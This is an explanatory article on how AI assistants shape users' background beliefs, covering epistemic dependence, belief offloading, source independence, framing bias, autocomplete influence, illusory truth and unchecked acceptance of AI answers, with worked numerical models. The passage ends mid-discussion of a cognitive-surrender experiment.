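# How AI systems shape users' background beliefs and epistemic dependence

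## What does it mean to depend on a source for background beliefs?

An AI assistant is a conversational product built on a large language model, which is trained on text to produce text. Some assistants also search the web. People now ask assistants questions they would once have taken to a library, a newspaper, a search engine or a better-informed friend, and often they ask nobody else. For example, a nurse who has just joined her hospital's ethics committee and has never read any moral philosophy asks an assistant to explain Kantian ethics. She gets a clear page of text that includes the claim that, for Kant, lying is always wrong. Three months later, the committee discusses a family who want the staff to tell a dying man that he is recovering, and she argues that anyone with Kantian sympathies has to oppose them. By then she has forgotten where she learned the point about lying. She also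 doesn't know that Kant scholars disagree about whether his principles rule out all lying, because the page didn't mention it.

Her premise about lying is a background belief, which is something a person takes for granted and reasons from, usually without remembering where it came from. Her colleagues may well challenge her conclusion, but they are less likely to challenge the premise because she uses it without arguing for it.

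The nurse acquired her belief through something close to testimony, the philosophers' term for the words or gestures one person uses to convey a belief to another. Most people know their own date of birth only by testimony. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) distinguish an assistant's output from ordinary testimony because a model composes a claim, while a human witness passes on a belief she already holds. That contrast is a little too sharp for the nurse's case, since the claim about Kant and lying had already appeared in many textbooks.

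Epistemic dependence means believing something because of a source whose grounds one doesn't have or can't assess. The nurse depends on the assistant because she hasn't read Kant and couldn't tell a good reading of him from a bad one. She relies on its answer when she uses it in a belief or a decision, whether or not it is right. Overreliance is accepting an answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a slightly wider definition, which also covers handing a task to a system when one shouldn't. It treats overreliance as behaviour, usually unintended, and distinct from trust. A person can therefore distrust an assistant and still overrely on it when busy, or trust it and still check its answers.

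People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will usually be right, but by this definition she is only complying, and her accuracy is little evidence of how she would respond to a bad answer.

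Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to something outside the head. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of keeping passwords on a computer. Offloading and dependence can each occur without the other. A person who stores her own passwords has offloaded some memory without deferring to anyone's judgement. The nurse could learn the assistant's whole page by heart, offloading none of the remembering, and still depend on the assistant because she lacks the grounds for what the page contains.

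### Why dependence alone is no fault

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that nearly everyone is in the nurse's position about nearly everything. His paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

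In Hardwig's account, person B has no evidence for a proposition *p* but has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons concern A, in particular whether A has carried out the inquiry that *p* requires. Hardwig gives two arguments that these reasons don't bear directly on *p*. First, the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. Second, a chain of people who defer to one another must end with someone who has the evidence, or nothing supports their belief. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, even if B can't conduct the inquiry, judge its quality or understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

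The opposing ideal comes from Kant, who made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig calls this ideal romantic and argues that people who always followed it would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than people who defer. Experts depend on others too. He describes a physics experiment on short-lived particles whose published report had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced. Asking other experts about an expert doesn't restore autonomy either, because the person asking must then trust their judgment of that expert.

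If the nurse had asked a professor of philosophy, she would have depended on the professor just as heavily, and nobody would have thought it odd. But Hardwig defends this dependence only for people who have good reasons to think that the source has done the work. He also allows a layperson to refuse deference when an expert has a stake in the answer or is acting in bad faith, and he admits that laypeople will sometimes believe false claims to expertise. Whether anyone can have such reasons to rely on an assistant is a separate question.

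### Belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues propose the term "belief offloading" for using external resources, intentionally or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. They class it as a special case of cognitive offloading. Unlike a phone number stored in a handset, which is only information, a belief is a commitment that guides what its holder does and infers.

Their definition has three conditions. The first, uptake, requires that the person come to hold *p* because of the system's output, whose framing, synthesis or recommendation made a real difference. Formation requires that she then endorse *p*, reason with it, or act on it. Integration requires that *p* last and keep guiding her thought and action in new settings. The nurse meets the uptake condition when she accepts the line about lying, and the formation condition when she argues from it in committee. If she is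 still using it a year later in a talk to student nurses, she has integrated the belief.

Uptake depends on what caused a belief, so a person can meet this condition while feeling that she made up her own mind. Finding out whether an assistant influenced people therefore requires some idea of what they would have believed without it, and asking them is not enough to settle the question.

The paper's longest example is about groceries. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a model which grocery shop to go to, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. He starts shopping there regularly. In time other people come to see him as one of the "posh" set, and so does he, though he never endorsed that identity and his own values might have led him to ALDI, a cheaper chain. Months later a friend points out that most of their circle shops at ALDI. For contrast, Guingrich and colleagues describe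 a user who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and products. The model answers that Waitrose is closest and has a better reputation for quality, but ALDI, slightly further away, costs less. The user picks ALDI. He has offloaded the searching and comparing but made the decision himself, so this is plain cognitive offloading.

The two users ask different questions and get different kinds of answer, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. It is also hard to say what proposition the Waitrose shopper has come to believe, since someone can acquire a shopping habit and a social image without having any particular opinion about supermarkets. Another of their examples fits the definition better. A user wants help wording a message to a romantic partner, and the model's reply provides the wording but also endorses the user's frustration and describes the partner's conduct as inconsiderate.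 The user starts an argument on the assumption that the partner doesn't respect him, and the assumption affects his later decisions about the relationship.

Guingrich and colleagues also separate offloading from delegation. Someone who asks an assistant to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then decides, has delegated the research, while someone who endorses a claim mainly because the assistant's answer endorsed it has offloaded the belief. The line between the two will be blurry in practice. The definition of offloading is also unsettled, because the paper presents the three conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, but then allows that uptake and formation may be enough and that offloading comes in degrees. That is acceptable for a philosophical concept, but anyone who wants to count cases will need a threshold, which the paper doesn't give.

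### Do changes spread from one belief to others?

The larger worry in the proposal is that an offloaded belief may change a person's other beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues draw here on the BENDING model (Beliefs, Evidence, Norms, Dynamic Information Networked Graphs), a psychological framework that Vlasceanu, Dyckovsky and Coman (2024) proposed in *A Network Approach to Investigate the Dynamics of Individual and Collective Beliefs*. In the model, a person's beliefs form a network together with her evidence and her sense of what other people expect. When one belief changes, its neighbours shift too, and the more strongly tied ones shift more. A change in a central belief with many strong ties can therefore affect a good part of the network, while a change in an outlying belief has little effect on the rest. Guingrich and colleagues call this spreading change a cascade and expect it to follow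 integration in some cases.

They also describe a simpler way for beliefs to spread. A person might adopt an assistant's view of which news outlets are reliable, then pick up dozens of beliefs from those outlets without weighing them. Ordinary inference from a premise is enough to explain this, without a special theory of belief networks. This kind of spread is probably the more serious one for background beliefs, because their whole role is to serve as premises.

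This is a conceptual proposal. Guingrich and colleagues ran no experiment on belief offloading, and they leave the size and direction of its effects on populations as empirical questions. Researchers have separately tested whether a change in one belief spreads to others, mostly with political attitudes, where they call this dynamic constraint. The results count against the strong version of the idea. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments that gave randomly chosen people information bearing directly on one issue but not on a second, then measured opinions on both. The treatments changed opinions on the target issue but produced significant changes on other issues in only 9 of 144 opportunities. The average spillover was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from −8% to 6%, according to the *Errata on Coppock and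 Green (2022)*, which corrects a printed figure of 1.4%. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Political elites, whose opinions are far more ideologically consistent than other people's, showed the same lack of spillover.

Other experiments do find that a change in one belief can spread to related ones. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, mapped the network of attitudes in two samples of about 3,000 Americans each, registered their predictions in advance, and then shifted one attitude. Attitudes closer to it in the network typically changed more. García-Arch, Ballestero-Arnau and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems*, had 300 Americans rate 20 pseudoscientific statements twice. In the second round, participants saw how far a national sample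 agreed with each statement after they rated it. Of the five mathematical models compared, the best fit let a surprise about one statement carry over to correlated statements, but gave people's initial convictions a weight of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the feedback was other people's opinions, some of the change may be conformity.

The published record may also overstate the evidence for dynamic constraint. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, describes it as "regularly tested, and rarely found", and adds that almost all researchers who look for it, himself included, leave their trials unpublished.

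So cascades among opinions that people already hold look weak and hard to produce. The nurse, however, had no views on Kant for the new claim to contradict. If initial convictions are what limit belief change, a new claim might meet less resistance on a subject where a person has none, but none of these experiments tested that guess.

### When a second source adds something

The nurse could have checked the answer against at least one other source before accepting it. How much this would have helped depends on whether the other source was independent, meaning that its errors did not have the same origin as the assistant's.

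In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four merely repeated it.

The formal version uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Write *H* for the claim, *X* for the event that one source affirms it, and *Y* for the event that another source does too. The weight of the two together is

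$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures the evidence *X* provides alone, and the right-hand fraction measures what *Y* adds for someone who already knows *X*. If the second source always copies the first, it is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1 and *Y* adds nothing. Goldman points out that a source that copies the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, is still useless as a check if it repeats false claims as often as true ones. He calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

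Suppose the nurse starts at even odds on the claim about Kant, and each source's report on its own favours it 4 to 1. After hearing one source, she should put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the second source is independent, its report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second source copied the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, though she may well feel surer because two sources agree.

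The second source may also be only partly independent of the first. Suppose it usually agrees with the first but catches some of its mistakes, so that it agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false. The right-hand fraction is then 1.5, and the odds that the claim is true are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

Goldman describes two ways for a source to earn this extra weight. It can reach its view without relying on the other source at all, as a separate eyewitness or experiment does. Or it can start from the other source's reasons and look hard for errors in them before agreeing. A colleague who read Kant at university gives the nurse the first kind of check, and a philosopher who looks for errors in the assistant's page gives her the second. A colleague who asked the same assistant the same question last week gives her very little, even if he sounds confident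 and has forgotten where he got his answer.

It can be hard to tell when two sources share an origin. Two websites may have copied the same encyclopedia entry, and two assistants from different companies may repeat the same error because their makers trained them on much the same text. Such shared errors matter more when many people consult the same few systems. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that one may treat experts as independent until something indicates otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field share influences too often for independence to be a good default.

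Coady disputes this argument in *When experts disagree*. He holds that the principle behind it is not true in general, that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and the rumour are unconvincing examples. The worked odds don't need the general principle, because they stipulate that the second source copies the first. But a given pair of real sources may not fit that stipulation. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works through three cases of a person who defers to two experts, and shows that the right response to their opinions depends on what the person already believes about how the experts are related. The nurse would therefore have to know something about where her sources got their views, and people seldom know this.

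### How an assistant differs from older sources

An encyclopedia shows every reader the same entry, so when one reader points out a mistake, others can check it. A newspaper story usually has a reporter's name on it, and the paper has a reputation and rivals. A page of search results lists several sources together. The ranking steers people towards the top, but they have to choose what to open and have some chance of noticing if the sources disagree.

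An AI assistant merges its source material into a single answer worded for one user's question. The user can ask about that answer and get a revised version within seconds, which no encyclopedia allows. Another user with the same question may get different text, so there is no shared page for others to correct. When the assistant searches the web, its answer may include links, but the answer is complete without them.

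Guingrich and colleagues say AI assistants differ from books, the media and search engines mainly because conversation is social and the content adapts to the individual user. They expect both differences to give assistants more influence over belief than those earlier sources have had. They base this expectation on how the systems work and did not measure the influence.

A newspaper reader can usually identify the A in Hardwig's formula and ask others about A's record. The nurse can look into the company that made the assistant, and perhaps into how often its answers are right, but the sentence about lying has no particular author whose reading of Kant she could ask about.

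## How does an answer become something a person takes for granted?

The nurse began with no view about Kant and lying, got a selective answer, perhaps saw the claim again in later conversations, forgot where she had read it, and then used it as a premise in an argument. Researchers have studied most of these steps, but separately and with different materials. Some used text from language models, while others used trivia statements that psychologists wrote decades before such models existed. The full sequence is therefore inferred from separate experiments, and some steps have much better support than others.

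### Questions on which the user has no view

Someone with no opinion on a subject has little to weigh an answer against. Experimenters have mostly assumed this when choosing their topics, without testing it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had people read about two events in American history that few Americans know today. Karell explained the choice in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, saying that the researchers would probably have found no effect with famous events such as the attacks of September 11, because many people already have firm attitudes about them. His guess is reasonable, but the study included no famous event for comparison.

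A prior view probably weakens a text's influence without blocking it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repeating such claims made them more believable to people who accept climate science. The experiment did not involve AI assistants, but it suggests that being informed offers only partial protection.

### What an answer includes, emphasises and presupposes

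An answer can favour one side even if every sentence in it is accurate. An account of a strike might open with the workers' wages or with the disruption to the city, and might leave either one out. An answer can also presuppose a claim, treating it as settled while asserting something else. Suppose the nurse's page had said, "Because Kant forbade every lie, critics asked what he would say to a murderer looking for his victim." Most readers will think about the murderer, and few will stop to consider the disputed claim in the opening clause.

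Latent bias is a slant in a model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for in the prompt. To measure its effect on readers, Shu and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,912 people, sampled to resemble the US population. The experiment used two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

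Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers asked the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first used survey data to give it a set of political opinions. All three AI versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

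| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Shu and colleagues describe the difference between 3.47 and 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This description makes the difference sound larger than it is, because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5, halfway between the two labels.

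All three differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the default result is fragile. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for no effect. This doesn't contradict the overall result, because a small effect is harder to detect in a smaller group. But the evidence for latent bias rests on an average difference that a study of this size could only just detect.

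The evidence for framing in general is better. The liberal and conservative versions came from the same model and covered the same events accurately, yet their readers ended up 0.31 points apart. The liberal version moved all three groups of readers by about 0.2 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's leaning.

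Comparing the default version with Wikipedia is less informative about framing, since the two may differ in ways unrelated to politics. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either, and the study can't show which of the two sources, which differ by 0.10, is closer to a fair account.

The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and found that it tended to give them a liberal framing too, even with a plainer instruction. But they measured readers' opinions for only two events and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. They also asked for opinions immediately after each summary, and participants read a text they were given rather than asking their own question. Any effect on someone who asks out of curiosity could be larger or smaller.

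The experiment doesn't separate the effect of presupposition from the effects of selection or tone. In a related experiment, reported in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a chatbot inserted small pieces of misinformation into its conversations, and users then had more false memories and fewer correct ones. A false detail inserted mid-conversation works somewhat like a presupposition, but this is only indirect evidence about grammatical presupposition.

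### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also use assistants to help them write, and a slanted suggestion can end up in their own prose. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this, using GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest, split into two groups, used an editor that suggested the next words whenever they paused, and they could accept the words by pressing a key. Without telling them, the researchers had set the model to argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

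Independent judges then rated the sentences. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those with the favourable model were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of the group with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effects on survey answers were *d* = 0.22 for the favourable model and *d* = 0.19 for the critical one.

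The wish to finish sooner partly explains why paid participants' writing followed the model, since the writing of those who finished quickly followed it more closely. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time for five sentences, still wrote in the direction of the model's opinion.

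Few participants noticed the slant in the model's suggestions. Only 10% of those who shared the model's opinion thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. A user can therefore absorb a model's slant without noticing it.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the model a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. The study is therefore evidence of what a slanted assistant can do, but it doesn't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. The researchers also didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task. They relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable, and afterwards asked people to recall what they had thought.

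A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, addressed that second weakness. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing, and some had no help. Attitudes in the group with suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than in the group without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments can't fully explain the shift.

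The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. Williams-Ceci concludes that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough to cause it. But these participants chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the randomly assigned groups.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and asked for participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions moved towards the model's side in the groups that received suggestions but did not move in the control group. Many people already have opinions about the death penalty, so the suggestions can evidently sway people who already hold a view. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote,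 made no difference.

The team doesn't know why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or they may find the model's arguments easier to recall afterwards. They may also infer what they think from their own text, as an onlooker would. If so, the user would wrongly believe that the opinion came from her, because she would remember writing it herself.

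In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election. For auto-complete to have that effect, the shift in views would have to last until polling day and change votes, but the experiments measured only short-term attitudes.

### Repetition makes a claim feel true

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts an early study by Hasher and colleagues in which participants judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they judged a mixture of old and new statements and rated the old ones as more valid, whether true or false.

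Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated the effect at 0.37 (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), on a scale much like Cohen's *d*. Results varied a lot between studies. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41), perhaps because people read headlines more warily. An assistant's explanatory prose is probably more like the plain statements.

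The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily the mind processes something. People process a familiar sentence more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Fluency is often a fair guide, since true claims tend to get repeated. It misleads when the repetitions all come from one source, as they would if the nurse read the claim about Kant in four conversations with the same assistant.

An assistant seldom repeats itself word for word, so it matters whether a paraphrase has the same effect. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a statement exactly and repeating its gist, although only 16 of their 366 results involved gist. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that more repetitions made the statements seem truer.

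Repetition had a much smaller later effect in studies that asked people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it (0.10) than in studies where they just read it (0.47). This protection seems to wear off after about two days. When experimenters indicated at first reading that a statement was false, people later rated it slightly less true than a new one. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. That fits the failure of warnings in the co-writing study, and suggests that people need to know which claim is doubtful.

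Most of this evidence comes from short statements that experimenters supplied, rather than from conversations with an assistant. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information* comes closer. The study used a language model to reword messages that US disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly in identical words. The new versions varied in vocabulary but kept the meaning, and they increased readers' belief in the false claims and their sense that many people agreed. Those messages seemed to come from many people, though. When an assistant gives one user the same claim on several occasions, the effect could be weaker because the user knows that she is hearing from a single source.

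### Losing track of the source

People can question a belief more easily if they remember where they got it. Much of the best-known research on memory and the internet is about a slightly different question.

The "Google effect" comes from four experiments that Sparrow and colleagues published in *Science* in 2011. They reported that people who expected to be able to look something up later remembered it less well, but remembered better where to find it. They also reported that people seemed to be thinking about the internet after hard trivia questions. The evidence for this was a version of the Stroop task, in which participants identify the colour of a printed word. Participants were slower with words like "Google", presumably because the words' meaning distracted them.

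The Stroop finding has failed to replicate. A large replication project by Camerer and colleagues (2018) tested it on 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the project had shown each word too often, used outdated computer terms and changed the memory task that accompanied the words. Hesselmann took those objections into account when he repeated the test with 117 people (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, 2020). The data from the 89 people he analysed were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

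Neither replication repeated the recall experiments, so they don't count against the memory finding. Later work on saving information gives that finding some indirect support. In *Digital amnesia*, for example, people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them considerably worse than people who only looked.

Even if the recall finding is sound, it is almost the reverse of what happened to the nurse, who remembers the claim but has forgotten where it came from. Sparrow's participants forgot the information and remembered where it was. The Google effect is good evidence that people rely on external storage, but not that they lose track of sources.

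A different line of research is closer to her case. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments and found that people who had searched the internet mistook access to information for their own understanding. After searching for explanations, participants rated their ability to explain things higher, even on questions unrelated to their searches. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen, and it didn't require a successful search. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

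This research was on search engines, and the effect came from the difference between searching and reading. Asking an assistant resembles searching, because the user poses a question, but it also resembles reading, because the answer arrives ready-made. It is therefore hard to predict whether using an assistant would produce the same effect. The experiments also measured people's general confidence in their own knowledge, and a person could overrate her knowledge while still remembering where she read a particular claim.

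Research on repetition offers more direct evidence about particular claims. PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along* describes a series of experiments in which people read statements and later said whether they had already known them. They were more likely to claim prior knowledge of statements that the experimenters had repeated. In one experiment, 197 participants also had to say how they knew, by choosing a source such as a book, a newspaper, television or another person, or admit that they hadn't known after all. They still claimed more prior knowledge of the repeated statements. They had mistaken something they read during the study for something they already knew, which is roughly what happened to the nurse. But the experiments didn't test AI answers, and they can't show how often people make the same mistake months after a conversation with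 an assistant.

### Using the claim as a premise

Guingrich and colleagues treat a belief as something a person reasons from and acts on, so asking people whether they agree with a claim is a poor test of this last step. Someone might tick "agree" and never use the claim again, or rely on it constantly without realising she believes it.

The history experiment comes closer to testing this than it first appears to. Participants read about a strike in 1919, but the researchers asked them about strikes in general, so any effect meant that an account of one event had changed opinions on a wider question. Some readers may have reasoned from the facts they had just learned, while others may only have picked up a sympathetic tone. The average results can't distinguish between the two. The wider question was also closely related to the text. When Coppock and Green looked for effects on other political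 issues, they found almost none.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes another experiment, which followed people after the AI advice had stopped. Participants classified images in a task presented as medical, with biased recommendations from a fictitious AI system, and then did the task alone. They kept making the system's kind of error. They had adopted a pattern of judgement and applied it to new images, which is a practical form of using something as a premise. But the advice consisted of classifications without written explanations, and the participants knew they had just worked with an AI system.

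To test the nurse's case properly, researchers would put a disputed claim in the background of an assistant's answer, wait some weeks, and then give people a problem they could solve with or without the claim. They would record who used the claim and who could say where it came from. They would also need a group that had never seen the claim, since some people would have believed it anyway.

### How small effects could add up

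The differences in the history experiment were modest, as Karell stressed. He added that they might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but that this would need further research. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how that could happen.

Suppose a person's opinion on some question is a number from 0 to 100. Her assistant's answers lean towards 60, while all her other sources sit at 50. In each round of reading, her opinion moves 5% of the way towards the average of what she reads, weighted by how much of it comes from each source. Write *b* for her opinion and *s* for the assistant's share of her reading. Then

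$$b_{\text{new}} = b + 0.05\,(m - b), \qquad m = 60s + 50(1 - s)$$

Her opinion stops changing when *b* equals *m*. If the assistant supplies 20% of her reading, *m* is 52, and if it supplies 90%, *m* is 59. The table shows two people who both start at 50.

| Rounds of reading | Assistant supplies 20% | Assistant supplies 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.10 | 50.45 |
| 10 | 50.80 | 53.61 |
| 50 | 51.85 | 58.31 |
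| No further change | 52.00 | 59.00 |

After one round, the heavier user's opinion has moved less than half a point, one twentieth of the eventual change, and an experimenter who measured it then might reasonably call the effect negligible. The 5% figure determines only how fast her opinion moves. Where it settles depends on the assistant's slant and on how much of her reading comes from the assistant, so a person with varied sources ends up close to 50 however long she continues. One can't just multiply a small effect by the number of conversations, because the heavier user's opinion levels off at 59.

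The result is sensitive to several untested assumptions. One is that each shift lasts until the next round. The history and co-writing experiments measured opinions soon after people read or wrote, and only studies that follow people for weeks can show how much remains. If 5% of the accumulated shift faded between rounds, the heavier user would settle at about 54.4, so even slow forgetting would halve the effect. She might also keep giving weight to her starting view. If it counted for half of the average in every round, she would settle at 54.5.

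The formula also assumes that every round has the same effect. The twentieth answer might have less effect than the first because it adds nothing new, or more because the claim has become familiar. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated interaction with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's judgement. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. This is evidence that repeated exposure can build up a bias in quick judgements of faces, but the experiment didn't test opinions formed from prose.

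People also don't necessarily weigh sources by how much they read of each. Someone might get 90% of her reading from an assistant and still give more weight to one friend who knows the subject. The calculation holds the assistant at 60 every time, although its slant may vary with the topic and the wording of the question, and may change when the company updates the model. Finally, the calculation keeps the other sources at 50. If the journalists and friends she consults have asked the same assistant, their average will drift towards 60 too, and having several sources will protect her less than the table suggests.

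## Why do people accept answers without checking them?

Other sources can only protect people who look at them. The nurse could have compared the page about Kant with an encyclopedia entry in about ten minutes, but she didn't. Not checking may have been a reasonable decision given what she knew when she asked.

### What a check costs and what it is worth

Checking takes time, and it only helps if the answer is wrong and the other source exposes the error. Write *e* for the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* for the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* for the loss from believing a wrong answer, and *c* for the cost of checking. On average, a check pays if

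$$e \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a wrong belief about Kant would cause the nurse two hours of trouble, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a ten-minute check in an encyclopedia would catch 60% of the assistant's errors. Checking would save her 3.6 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. If the assistant were wrong 15% of the time, checking would save her 10.8 minutes on average, so she should check.

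It is harder to judge whether a background belief is worth checking, because people don't know what they will later use it for. When the nurse asked about Kant, she didn't know she would later base an argument on the answer in a case about a dying man, so a mistake seemed almost harmless.

A record of mostly correct answers would also mislead her about the error rate. If she checked one answer in twenty, then with the figures above she would discover about one error in every 670 answers, although about 33 of those answers were wrong. The assistant would seem almost infallible. A programmer finds out about some bad answers without checking, because the code doesn't run, but a slightly wrong account of Kant causes no such failure.

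### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender", is more than a way to save effort. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people keep control of the reasoning. Their preprint reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 participants.

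The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. Participants with access to an assistant built on GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

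The table gives the percentage of puzzles that participants answered correctly in two of the experiments.

| Group | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those who had an assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

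The second figure overstates the assistant's influence. Its faulty answer was the mistake people are tempted to make anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. That drop is an average that includes people who never opened the chat. If having the chat available made no difference to them, accuracy fell by about 27 points among those who did open it. So of the roughly 80% who went along with a wrong answer, about a third would otherwise have got the puzzle right.

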